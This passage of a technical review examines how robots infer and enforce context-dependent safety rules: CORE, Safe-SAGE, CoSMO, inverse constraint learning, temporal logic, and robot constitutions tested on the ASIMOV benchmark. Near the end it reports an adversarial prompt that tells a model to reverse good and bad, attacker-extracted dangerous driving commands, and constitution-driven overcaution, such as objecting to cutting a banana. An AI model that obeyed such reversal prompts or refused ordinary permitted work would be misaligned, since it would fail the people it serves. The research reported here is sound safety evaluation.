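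The filter enforces the model's answer whether it is right or wrong, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Brunke and colleagues repeat the question and take a majority vote, which removes errors that vary between attempts but keeps those the model makes every time. Santos and colleagues suggest that future work calibrate the VLM's output, which would give a measured error rate for turning a sentence into a region. Conformal prediction could provide that rate, but it would need held-out examples of people's sentences matched with the regions they meant, from homes similar to the one where the robot will work.

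## Can a robot infer the applicable rule from what it sees?

A wet-floor sign warns people to keep off the floor around it, and a robot should understand that without being told. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that infers such rules from camera images while the robot drives. CORE starts with general instructions but no map or list of hazards. The paper also tries to guarantee that the robot follows the rules it infers, using a theorem that limits the probability of entering an unsafe area.

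### From a wet-floor sign to a speed limit

Suppose a small robot is driving down a hospital corridor towards a wet-floor sign. A VLM, Gemma 3 27B, receives the camera image and a fixed prompt. The prompt doesn't mention wet-floor signs or any other particular hazard. It describes five categories: solid obstacles, objects that indicate danger nearby, people and things that deserve some distance, objects arranged as a barrier, and surfaces meant for travel. The model has to sort what it sees into these categories and express the resulting rules with four operators:

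- ON(floor) means the visible surface of the floor.
- NEAR(table) means the table itself, which the robot could hit.
- AROUND(wet floor sign) means the sign and the area around it.
- BETWEEN(cone) means the gaps between several cones that form a line.

The model also marks each region as safe or unsafe. If the corridor contains a table as well as the wet floor sign, a correct answer marks ON(floor) as safe, and NEAR(table) and AROUND(wet floor sign) as unsafe.

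SAM 3, a model that finds the pixels belonging to a named object, then outlines the floor, the table and the sign. AROUND widens the sign's outline with a 50-pixel brush. BETWEEN, which was not used here, would fill the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around all the cones. CORE keeps only the safe-region pixels that are not also in an unsafe region, so the floor next to the sign no longer counts as safe.

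As in Santos and colleagues' system, depth measurements place each pixel in the room. CORE sorts the resulting points into a grid of 20-centimetre cells and makes an estimate for each cell:

probability that the cell is safe = safe points / (safe points + unsafe points)

If a cell beside the sign has 12 safe points and 18 unsafe ones, the estimate is 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the cell counts as unsafe.

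The barrier function h is the distance from the robot to the edge of the safe area, counted as negative if the robot is outside it. CORE uses α(h) = 0.25h, the same speed limit as in the earlier point-robot example, so a robot heading straight for the sign slows down and stops at the edge of the patch.

The patch's physical size varies because AROUND works in pixels. A 50-pixel brush normally adds 25 pixels on each side. With the simulated camera, that is about 64 centimetres when the sign is 7 metres away and 27 centimetres at 3 metres. With the real robot's camera, the figures are 32 and 14 centimetres. The size of the danger zone therefore depends on how far the robot was from the sign when it took the picture, not on how much of the floor is wet.

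### A theorem about hazards not yet noticed

The barrier condition can protect the robot only from hazards already on the grid. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore assume that CORE flags every unsafe region before the robot enters it, and use a theorem to bound how often this assumption fails.

Let r be the distance from the robot to the nearest unsafe region that it has not yet detected. The theorem uses the quantity c/(r + ℓ), where c and ℓ are positive constants, which grows as the robot gets closer to the hazard. With their values, c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, it is 0.24 at 4 metres, 0.91 at 1 metre and 10 on contact. The theorem says that if the robot always gathers enough observations to ensure that

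expected value of c/(r + ℓ) ≤ (δ − γ) × c/ℓ

then

P(the robot ever leaves the safe set) ≤ δ

Here c/ℓ is the value on contact. For δ = 0.1 and γ = 0, the expected value must stay at or below 1, which is a tenth of the value on contact.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, which also applies to gambling. Someone who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without going into debt, has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching £10. In the same way, a quantity that starts at 1 or less, never goes negative and never rises on average has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10. The quantity must never rise on average, because a limit on its average at each instant would not bound the chance of failure over the whole run. Ravichandran and colleagues state that the controllers in their calculation meet this requirement.

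Calculating the expected value requires a detection function, m(r), a lower limit on the chance that one new observation reveals an unsafe region at distance r. If observations fail independently, the chance that k of them all miss the region is at most (1 − m)ᵏ. But a sign that is hard to recognise in one image is probably hard to recognise in the next. The theorem therefore allots a share, γ, of the total allowed risk, δ, to contexts in which the detection function may be completely wrong, and the rest, δ − γ, to chance failures in all other contexts.

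### How many looks does the robot get?

For their experiments, Ravichandran and colleagues assume that the robot starts at least 4 metres from any undetected hazard and moves at up to 0.35 m/s. It therefore takes at least 11.4 seconds to reach the hazard, which is enough time for three inferences at about three seconds each. The VLM correctly named 85% of the unsafe regions in a test on 100 images, but they use 75% to allow for sampling error. The chance of missing a hazard three times in a row is then 0.25³, or 1.6%. With these figures, they obtain a guarantee at δ = 0.1, meaning that at least 90% of runs should be safe.

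The result depends heavily on inference time and the robot's speed. Measured inference times were longer than three seconds, averaging 4.1 seconds in the model comparison and taking about 4.4 seconds in the full system, plus 0.75 seconds for grounding. At 0.35 m/s, the robot therefore has time for only two observations, and the chance that both miss is 6.25%. At 0.5 m/s, it covers 4 metres in 8 seconds, just short of the 8.2 seconds needed for two 4.1-second inferences. If it completes only one, the chance of a miss is 25%.

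The calculation also places the three observations at 4, 2.7 and 1.3 metres from the hazard, but CORE discards measurements closer than 3 metres because nearby objects block the camera's view of the scene. It discards those beyond 7 metres because depth estimates are poor at that range. A sign visible from 7 metres away gives the robot 4 metres of travel with usable images. A sign that first appears 4 metres away, round a corner, gives it only one metre, or about three seconds.

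Independence matters even more. The main text reserves a third of the risk for γ, but the published calculation sets γ to zero, which Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge isn't conservative. If the VLM always failed in a quarter of contexts and always succeeded in the others, its average would still be 75%, but extra observations would not help and only 75% of runs would be safe. The 90% guarantee can break even if the VLM always fails in only one context in ten. If it detects 83% of hazards in the other contexts, its average is again 75%, and three observations leave a failure rate of 10.4%.

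The theorem also assumes that one correct observation is enough, but the grid adds up evidence from every observation. When the VLM overlooks the sign, it still marks the floor as safe, and the points around the sign count as evidence of safety that a later correct observation has to outweigh. If every observation adds the same number of points to a cell, the robot needs at least two correct observations out of three, which happens only 84% of the time at 75% accuracy. Closer views add more points, so later observations may count for more, but the theorem doesn't account for how the grid combines observations.

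The 90% figure also cannot apply to all routes regardless of length. If a robot drives straight at ten hazards in turn, and each has an independent 1.6% chance of going undetected in all three observations, the robot has about a 15% chance of missing at least one.

### Sixty simulated runs and thirty real ones

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In six unsafe tasks, the nominal controller tried to drive through a line of cones, close to a working forklift, up to a wet-floor sign, too near a person, over a kerb or across grass. Another six tasks were safe, including ones in a narrow aisle and a hospital waiting area, so the filter needed to let the robot through. They ran each task five times from different starting positions.

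The evaluation compared CORE with three other versions. The oracle received the correct rules in advance. The no-context version had a language model write rules from the same prompt before the run, without seeing any images. The geometric version avoided only physical obstacles.

| Version | Unsafe tasks: violation prevented | Safe tasks: completed |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
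| CORE | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| No context | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Geometric | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The gap between 5 and 28 is strong evidence that looking at the scene helps. Without images, the language model could only write general rules, such as avoiding anything that indicates a hazard, and these worked only in obvious cases.

CORE's two violations happened because the VLM identified the hazard too late. In one run, it listed a bin and a table as obstacles but missed a wet-floor sign in plain view, and its written justification was that there were no hazards. It handled the same task correctly in the other four runs. The third failure was a safe run in which noise in the depth measurements created a false obstacle.

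In laboratory tests on a real Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 unsafe tasks and 13 of 15 safe ones. The geometric version completed every safe task but prevented no violations. One of CORE's four failures came from an overcautious rule. The other three were grounding errors, in which the system put a constraint in the wrong place or misidentified an object.

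In simulation and on the robot, the barrier function always enforced the region it was given. The failures occurred because that region was sometimes the wrong one to protect, which is a failure of protection validity.

CORE prevented 93% of violations in simulation, which Ravichandran and colleagues say supports their 90% guarantee. But with 28 successes in 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 78% to 99%, and five runs of the same task are not independent tests. The 100 calibration images also came from the experimental setup, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well CORE would work in a different building. Calibration measured only whether the VLM named the right rule, but most failures on the real robot happened after that step.

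### Which model and which prompt?

The same 100 images were used to compare five open models, all compressed to use less memory. The table shows how often each model correctly named the safe and unsafe regions.

| Model | Safe regions | Unsafe regions | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 77% | 73% | 26.6 s |
| Llava 34B | 49% | 56% | 6.0 s |
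| Llava 13B | 0% | 0% | 2.7 s |

Llava 13B scored zero because it never produced output in the required format. Qwen3-VL reasons before it answers, but it was less accurate than Gemma 3 27B. A robot moving at 0.35 m/s would travel more than 9 metres while waiting for its answer. These models are small enough to fit on a single graphics card, so their scores don't show what the largest models could do.

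The table also shows how much the theorem relies on independent errors. In the 11.4 seconds before it reaches a hazard, the robot could complete five inferences with the smaller Gemma model, but only two with the larger one. If errors were independent, the probability of missing the hazard on every inference would be 0.4% with the smaller model and 2.3% with the larger one, so the less accurate model would look safer. It would be safer if its errors came from blurry images, but not if it consistently misinterpreted wet-floor signs.

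The prompt also affected accuracy. Without the instructions on when to use each operator, the larger Gemma model's accuracy on unsafe regions fell from 85% to 80%. Without the written justification, it fell to 77%, and accuracy on safe regions fell from 91% to 61%, although each answer took only 2.8 seconds.

### Rules that do not describe a place

All four operators describe regions of space, and the test scenarios match them closely. AROUND applies to wet-floor signs and forklifts, BETWEEN to lines of cones, and ON to pavements and grass. The experiments therefore test whether CORE picks the right region, but not how many everyday rules can be expressed as regions of space.

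Many safety rules are not only about where the robot is. A robot that should keep a cup upright, hand over a knife with the edge facing away or leave the electricity on outside scheduled maintenance can break the rule while standing in a permitted place. Even some spatial rules are hard to express, because BETWEEN takes only one class of object. It can forbid the gap between two cones but not the gap between a cone and a wall. It also can't represent the cord that connects a lamp to a pitcher. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest adding rules about time, which would help with the maintenance example if the robot could find out the schedule.

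Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, constrain the robot's motion instead of its location. Their humanoid may punch a pillar but not a person, even though its arm moves in the same way. The engineer writes the rules in advance, and the robot uses its instructions and camera to decide which ones apply. A motion generator, a model that turns text into whole-body movement, then produces two examples for each active rule: an unsafe motion, such as striking someone, and a safe alternative. The safety margin is

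m(x) = −(distance from the safe example towards the unsafe one)

The margin depends only on how far a motion lies along the line from the safe example to the unsafe one. If the examples are 10 units apart, a proposed motion 6 units from the safe one along this line has a margin of −6, and the filter can bring the margin back to 0. The proof guarantees that each correction brings the motion closer to the safe side of the zero-margin boundary or keeps it there, but it doesn't guarantee that the fist misses.

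In tests with four motion generators, the system selected the intended rule in every unsafe case. Danger, measured as the rate of fast, extended limb movements, fell by 90% with three generators and by 80% with the fourth. Between 88% and 100% of harmless motions stayed within normal variation or moved closer to a safe alternative. The tests gave the system the names of people and objects in the scene, so they didn't measure vision errors. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the system interrupted a punch when a person came into view. But the six rules covered only violence towards people, children and animals, and someone had to write each one.

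### Wider margins around people

CORE needs several seconds to interpret a scene, which is too slow to react when a person steps in front of the robot. *Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) focuses on applying known rules quickly instead of inferring them. Its four-legged robot recognises people, keeps a wider margin around them than around walls, and updates its map about 15 times a second. If a person leaves the camera's view, laser scanners track their position and the robot keeps them labelled as a person.

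The method computes a safety function h that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in the free space between them. It also computes a field of arrows, v, that point away from obstacles. An engineer sets the length of the arrows at each surface, using 1.7 for people and 0.5 for objects in one test. For a stationary scene and a fixed heading, the filter permits a velocity u only if

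v · u ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant unrelated to the γ in CORE's theorem. If the robot heads directly against the arrows, its speed can be at most γh divided by their length. With γh = 0.5, that is about 0.3 m/s for arrows of length 1.7 and 1 m/s for arrows of length 0.5. The robot therefore slows down sooner near people.

At the surface, h is zero, so the robot is not allowed to move inwards, however long the arrows are. The theorem therefore protects people and walls from contact but doesn't guarantee people any particular amount of extra room. It also assumes correct perception and applies to each heading separately. The proof doesn't cover turning, though the paper proposes two ways to fix this.

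In one experiment, a person drove a Unitree Go2 robot into a dead end, leaving it trapped between three walls and the person. With equal weights, it settled almost exactly in the centre of the remaining space. With the higher weight for people, it settled 32 centimetres further from the person. The weights had the intended effect, but an engineer chose them by hand. The robot had no way to work out that a patient on crutches might need more room than a nurse.

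Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, replace the fixed weights with a risk score for each object. The robot estimates four kinds of risk from camera images and laser measurements: the energy of a collision, the danger of something falling (or of the robot falling into a hole), sharpness and heat. It combines the four scores into

φ = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)

The arrow length is then 0.5 + 1.2φ, which ranges from the 0.5 that Safe-SAGE used for objects to the 1.7 it used for people. If the robot has no evidence about a risk, it assumes a value of 0.25. An object with no evidence on any of the four risks gets φ = 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68 and an arrow length of 1.32, so the robot treats unknown objects cautiously.

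In simulation, the robot made a wider detour around someone carrying a steaming pot and avoided a hole that a robot using the Safe-SAGE controller drove into. But some scores changed surprisingly little. When the robot's requested speed past a stationary object rose from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s, the average score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463, although the energy of a collision would have increased sixteenfold. The four risks also describe physical properties of the object itself, so a wet-floor sign, which is light, cold and stationary, would probably get a low score even though the floor around it is dangerous.

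### Learning new hazards on the job

A robot can also use a fast model for driving and consult a slower one about things it doesn't recognise. In *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the robot starts with an empty dictionary of hazards. A small onboard model computes a numerical description of each cell on the map. An expert, which can be a larger model in the cloud or a person, later returns the name of the object there and the clearance it needs. The robot adds both to its dictionary.

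The onboard model often confuses objects, so the robot considers every name in the dictionary that is close enough to the cell's description and uses the largest clearance any of them requires. If a cell might be a sofa that needs no extra clearance or a bathtub that needs 50 centimetres, the robot keeps 50 centimetres away. Adaptive conformal inference, the method that Cao and Bansal used for prediction errors, adjusts how close a name must be, with the aim of including the true names of all nearby objects 90% of the time.

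The long-run share of steps at which the robot comes too close to something is at most

α + τΔ + 2ε

Here α is the target error rate, τ is the expert's delay in steps, Δ is how much the distribution of errors can change in one step, and ε allows for errors that depend on one another. With α = 10%, a delay of 20 steps, a change of 0.2 percentage points per step and ε = 0, the limit is 14%.

This bound holds only if the expert is right and the dictionary already contains every relevant hazard. Until the expert has identified the first bathtub, the robot gives bathtubs no clearance beyond ordinary obstacle avoidance, unless they resemble something in the dictionary. The bound therefore doesn't cover first encounters, which are the main difficulty in an open world. Each category also has a fixed clearance, so the robot must keep the same distance from a stove whether it is on or off.

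In 2,195 simulated searches for objects, the share that ended with the robot too close to a hazard fell from 25.5% with geometric avoidance to 9.8%, and the share in which it found all its targets rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. Keeping a wide distance from everything reduced violations slightly further, to 8.9%, but reduced successful searches to 8.7%. In 30 trials on a real Go2, the onboard model's first guess was right 58% of the time, while the set of candidates included the true name 90.7% of the time.

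In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the robot collects whole rules rather than categories. The system keeps these rules in a library, written in ordinary language, and trains a small network to select those that apply to the present task and scene. Searching for rules worded like the task could return some that don't apply. For example, "Keep liquids away from electronics" resembles an instruction to move a laptop, but it doesn't apply if there is no liquid on the table.

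A planning model then writes a sequence of actions, and a second model, the inspector, checks it against the image. If the plan is unsafe, the inspector removes rules that don't apply, adds any that are missing and sends the corrected list back to the planner. After three failed inspections, the robot asks a person for help. If a third model approves a correction, the system adds any new rules to the library and retrains both the selector and the inspector.

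This could let a robot learn a rule about cords and pitchers after one close call. But the inspector approves sequences of actions, not motor commands, so a separate filter would still have to stop the lamp before the cord pulled tight. The system can also reinforce its own mistakes. If the inspector drops a rule that applies and the reviewing model also marks it as inapplicable, the selector learns from this as a correct example and becomes less likely to choose the rule next time.

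## Can constraints be learned from demonstrations, preferences or written principles?

The rule libraries and prompts described so far contain only what a person or a model has already put into words. People also reveal rules through their behavior, such as never carrying a full cup over the sofa. Inverse constraint learning aims to infer such rules from demonstrations in which nothing went wrong. The algorithm is given the routes people took and their goal, such as reaching the table quickly. It then looks for quicker routes that nobody took, because a rule against those routes would explain why people avoided them.

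### What a detour reveals

In a simple example, a room is a three-by-three grid of squares with a sofa in the middle square. A person carrying a cup starts on the left-hand square of the middle row and has to reach the right-hand square of that row, moving one square at a time and never diagonally. Going straight across would take two moves, but the person goes around by the top row, which takes four.

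The five squares on this route must be safe. If the person wanted the shortest safe route, the middle square must be forbidden. But we can't infer anything about the bottom row, because going round that way would also have taken four moves. Each of its three squares could be safe or forbidden, so 2³ = 8 failure sets fit the demonstration equally well. A second demonstration along the bottom row would leave only one of these sets.

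The conclusion about the middle square depends on what the person wanted. If they might have gone round it to look out of the window, the middle square could be safe too, and 16 failure sets fit the demonstration.

Even when only one candidate square remains, the reason for avoiding it is still unknown. It could be the sofa, the rug underneath or the cat asleep on top. Twenty more demonstrations in the unchanged room wouldn't show which it is, but one with the sofa moved might.

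### Learning someone else's brakes

More demonstrations can narrow down the forbidden set, but the set they reveal is larger than the failure set. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions the learner recovers every state from which failure is inevitable, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, these are the states where the value function V(x) is negative.

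The braking vehicle needs 3.6 metres to stop from 6 m/s, so a driver who never hits the wall also never gets within 3 metres of it at that speed. A driver trying to avoid only the wall would therefore drive the same way as one trying to avoid every state from which a crash is unavoidable. No number of safe demonstrations can reveal which aim the driver has.

The learning algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to do the task as well as possible under the current constraint, and then trains a classifier to tell the states that this policy visits from those that the demonstrators visit. In the idealised version that Qadri and colleagues analyse, the first policy has no constraint and visits every state at least occasionally. The best possible classifier then gives each state the score

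c(x) = log(policy's visit rate / demonstrators' visit rate)

If the policy visits a state 2% of the time and the demonstrators visit it 1% of the time, the score is log 2, or about 0.7. If the demonstrators never visit it, the score is infinite and the state counts as forbidden. The proof assumes that the demonstrators visit every state that isn't doomed. With a limited number of demonstrations, safe states that no demonstrator visited also look forbidden, like the bottom row of the room.

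Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle. Both cars move forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance can push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5, the sluggish one by only 0.7. If a car faces the obstacle and the disturbance pushes it from behind at full strength, the agile car can back away at 0.3, while the sluggish one still moves forward at 0.5 and has to turn in time.

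Policies that knew where the obstacle was produced about 200 demonstrations for each car. The learned constraints resembled the backward reachable tubes computed by a grid solver, and the sluggish car's constraint was larger. This supports the theorem, though only for a car with three state variables. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations covered poorly.

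The result matters when an engineer moves a learned constraint to another robot. Suppose the demonstrations came from the vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s², so the learned constraint forbids being closer than 3.6 metres to the wall at 6 m/s. A robot that brakes at 10 m/s² needs only 1.8 metres, so the constraint makes it more cautious than necessary. But a robot that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 7.2 metres, and if its filter treats the learned constraint as a finished safe set and waits until 3.6 metres to brake, the robot hits the wall at about 4.2 m/s.

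The weaker robot can avoid this by treating the learned constraint as a failure set and computing its own doomed states from it. Under Qadri and colleagues' own assumptions, this seems to add no unnecessary caution, although they expect the result to be too cautious in this case as well. They assume that every state doomed for the stronger robot is also doomed for the weaker one, so any run that is safe for the weaker robot already avoids the learned constraint. In the braking example, the recomputation gives exactly 7.2 metres.

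This suggests that the best demonstrator is an agile one, which can avoid failure from almost any state outside the failure set. Qadri and colleagues also propose collecting demonstrations from several machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. The result would then depend less on the braking limits of any one machine.

### Rules about order

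A set of forbidden positions can't express the rule that the paint-stained cloth needs. The robot may wipe the chair and it may rinse the cloth, but it must not wipe until it has rinsed. Linear temporal logic expresses such requirements with a few operators: G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The cloth rule is

(not wipe) U rinse

The control engineer Necmiye Ozay, with Glen Chou and Dmitry Berenson, developed a way to learn temporal logic formulas from demonstrations in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020). The learner must infer both the basic conditions, such as which positions count as "at the sink", and how the operators combine them. It is given only successful demonstrations and assumes the demonstrator was trying to keep a cost function low, though it doesn't know exactly which one.

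The assumption about cost is what makes order informative. Suppose a person stands by the chair with the cloth, and the sink is 3 metres away. They walk to the sink, rinse the cloth, walk back and wipe the chair, covering 6 metres. Three candidate rules allow this:

- Eventually wipe. The cheapest run covers 0 metres, so the whole walk was wasted.
- Eventually wipe and eventually rinse, in any order. The person could have wiped first and finished at the sink after 3 metres.
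- Eventually wipe, but not until the cloth is rinsed. The cheapest run covers 6 metres, which is what the person walked.

The demonstration is efficient only under the third rule. But people don't always take the shortest route, so a learner that tolerates 3 wasted metres must still consider the second rule possible. If the person had started at the sink instead, all three rules would have led to the same 3-metre walk, and the learner could have learned nothing about the order from the demonstration.

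### Preferences within the rules

People can also compare two runs and say which they prefer, which is often easier than giving a demonstration. But a system trained on such comparisons could learn to favour unsafe behaviour, especially if the training data contain few unsafe runs. To address this, the method Ozay and colleagues present in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) starts from written traffic rules and learns only how much weight to give each one.

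It uses signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous quantities such as speed. Each run gets a number called its robustness, which is positive if the run obeys the rules and negative if it breaks them, much as l(x) is for a single state. In a simplified version with two rules, about the gap to other vehicles and the speed limit, the weighted robustness is

score = min(w₁ × gap margin, w₂ × speed margin)

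where both weights are positive. Suppose one drive has a gap margin of 0.2 and a speed margin of 0.8, and another has margins of 0.6 and 0.3. With equal weights of 1, the second drive scores higher, at 0.3 against 0.2. If the passenger prefers the first, the learner can choose weights of 3 and 0.5, which give the first drive 0.4 and the second 0.15.

A third drive has a wide gap margin of 2 but slightly exceeds the speed limit, with a speed margin of −0.1. Its score is negative for any positive weights, so it always ranks below the other two. A learner that added the margins would rank it first, with a total of 1.9 against 1.0 and 0.9 for the others.

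*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) presents a later version of the method that also accepts rankings and demonstrations. The weights multiply one another in a complicated formula, which makes the best ones hard to find. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a standard solver can find the optimal weights. Karagulle and colleagues report that the method captured nuanced preferences in tests on robot navigation and real Formula 1 data. The safety of the ranking follows from the positive weights, so it doesn't depend on those tests.

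However, the method protects only rules that someone has written. Preferences here adjust behaviour within those rules and can't supply a missing one.

### Acting on several possible rules

When several formulas fit the evidence, a robot can keep all of them and give each a probability. Someone then has to define what it means to obey a rule that is only 80% likely. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) proposes four criteria. A run gets +1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each it doesn't.

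- Most likely: use only the score on the most probable formula.
- Maximum coverage: add up the scores on all the formulas, ignoring their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: multiply each score by the formula's probability and add up the results.
- Chance constrained: choose an acceptable risk δ, keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, and then add up the weighted scores on those.

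In one example, an agent can visit the four corners of a small map, here called A, B, C and X. One formula, with probability 0.8, requires a visit to C. Another, with probability 0.15, requires a visit to B and forbids C. The third, with probability 0.05, requires a visit to A and also forbids C. All three forbid X. No run can satisfy all three formulas, so the agent must choose between visiting C and visiting both A and B.

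| Criterion | Score for visiting C | Score for visiting A and B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | −1 | C |
| Maximum coverage | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | A and B |
| Minimum regret | 0.8 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.6 | −0.6 | C |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 | −0.65 | C |

Only the maximum coverage criterion chooses A and B, and that choice is 80% likely to be wrong. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, because it satisfies as many of them as possible. For formulas inferred from demonstrations, they consider minimum regret the natural choice.

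The other criteria can also lead to different choices. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the most likely formula would still favour C. Minimum regret would switch to A and B, because the two formulas that forbid C would have a combined probability of 0.6. With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained criterion would drop the least likely formula and choose C, which would score 0.05 against −0.05 for A and B.

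None of the four criteria accounts for how bad it would be to violate each formula. Suppose the formula with probability 0.05 forbids visiting C because going there could start a fire, and violating it is 100 times worse than violating either of the others. The expected harm of visiting C is then 0.15 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.15, compared with 0.8 for visiting A and B. An agent that minimizes regret as Shah and colleagues define it would still visit C. For safety requirements, each formula would need a weight for harm as well as a probability, and people would have to supply that weight.

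Shah and colleagues also had a real robot arm set a dinner table with eight pieces. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl are stacked, so the robot has to place them in that order. An earlier system had inferred 25 possible formulas for the task from 30 human demonstrations. The correct formula was the fourth most likely, and the most likely one left out part of the required order.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Order broken, real robot | Order broken, simulation | Different orders in simulation |
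|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 8 of 20 | 10,080 of 20,000 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20,000 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20,000 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20,000 | 1,962 |

Considering just three formulas removed almost all the errors, even though the correct formula wasn't among them. Those three presumably contained enough of the required order. The last column shows that the robot used fewer of the 6,720 valid orders for setting the table as it took more formulas into account. That hardly matters for a dinner table, but in a cluttered kitchen the orders it gave up might be the only ones available. The approach also needs a list of formulas that at least comes close to the correct one.

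### Writing a constitution for a robot

Demonstrations are slow to collect, and people don't want to stage dangerous situations, such as a child reaching for a chainsaw. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generate such situations artificially and turn them into a list of written rules, which they call a constitution. The robot's language model receives the rules in ordinary English at the start of its prompt.

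The process starts with a photograph of a real home or office. A VLM suggests a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator makes the change. The VLM then describes several contexts for the new picture, suggests good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules that would prevent the bad ones. Using the chainsaw to cut a table leg might be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler. One rule from this picture forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

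Thousands of such rules overlap and sometimes conflict. A merging step goes through them one at a time and adds a rule only if it isn't already covered by the constitution and creates no ethical conflict. Sermanet and colleagues also describe generating rules from hospital injury reports, but the robot constitutions they tested came entirely from images.

A language model then amends each rule by imagining a situation in which following it would be wrong, rewriting the rule to deal with that situation, and repeating the process. For example, a robot surgeon that obeyed Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids injuring a human, might refuse to make an incision that would save a patient's life. Under the amended law, the robot should minimise harm instead. Ten rounds of amendments tend to make the rules more general and much longer. One set of 32 rules grew from about 3,000 characters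 to 67,000.

### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

Sermanet and colleagues test constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. In one question, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and is in a hurry, and the instruction is to leave without putting up warning signs. Some questions include pictures, some are based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals, and others present ethical dilemmas. When the model is given a constitution, the question is whether the instruction violates it. The alignment rate is the share of answers that agree with human judgements.

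Each constitution was tested in two modes. In the adversary mode, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to keep following its constitution. The table shows some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
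| "Good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended ten times | 66,803 | 85.7% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two modes, and most of the improvement comes from the adversary mode. In normal mode, the best overall constitution raised the alignment rate by only about four percentage points, and a much shorter one did slightly better. Some of that gain may come from the wording of the question. Without a constitution, the model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is more ambiguous than asking whether it breaks a rule. They also compared 339 constitutions, so the best score is probably partly due to luck.

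The main reason to use a detailed constitution is therefore that it still works when something has corrupted the model's own judgement. "Be a good person" is little help to a model that has been told to reverse good and bad, but such a model can still follow "do not leave the fenced area" because that rule doesn't depend on what it considers good. However, detailed constitutions are long. The best one has nearly 300,000 characters, roughly as many as a short novel, and Sermanet and colleagues note that it is slow to use and hard for people to check.

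A separate test used seven dangerous commands that attackers had obtained from a model controlling a self-driving vehicle. A second model, which checked the commands against camera images, caught all seven when given some constitutions. It also caught all seven without a constitution when prompted to reason step by step and reminded that the situation was real. Every command was dangerous, so a checker that rejected everything would also have caught all seven.

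A written constitution can make a robot too cautious. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. One generated rule told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would make a household robot fairly useless. Sermanet and colleagues want people to edit each constitution for the place where the robot will work. They also say their constitutions are not meant for deployments that require safety guarantees.

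### From judging a situation to moving in it

ASIMOV questions give a model a description of a situation to judge, but a robot has to notice the danger itself, predict the effects of its own movements, and respond in time. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests more of these abilities with ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos, as well as questions about a particular robot's physical limits.

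The best models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely type of injury from four choices with an average accuracy of 92.3% when the situation was described in text. Models were less accurate at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for predicting whether an action would increase, reduce or eliminate the risk, and 66% for predicting how severe the danger would be afterwards. They were also less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.

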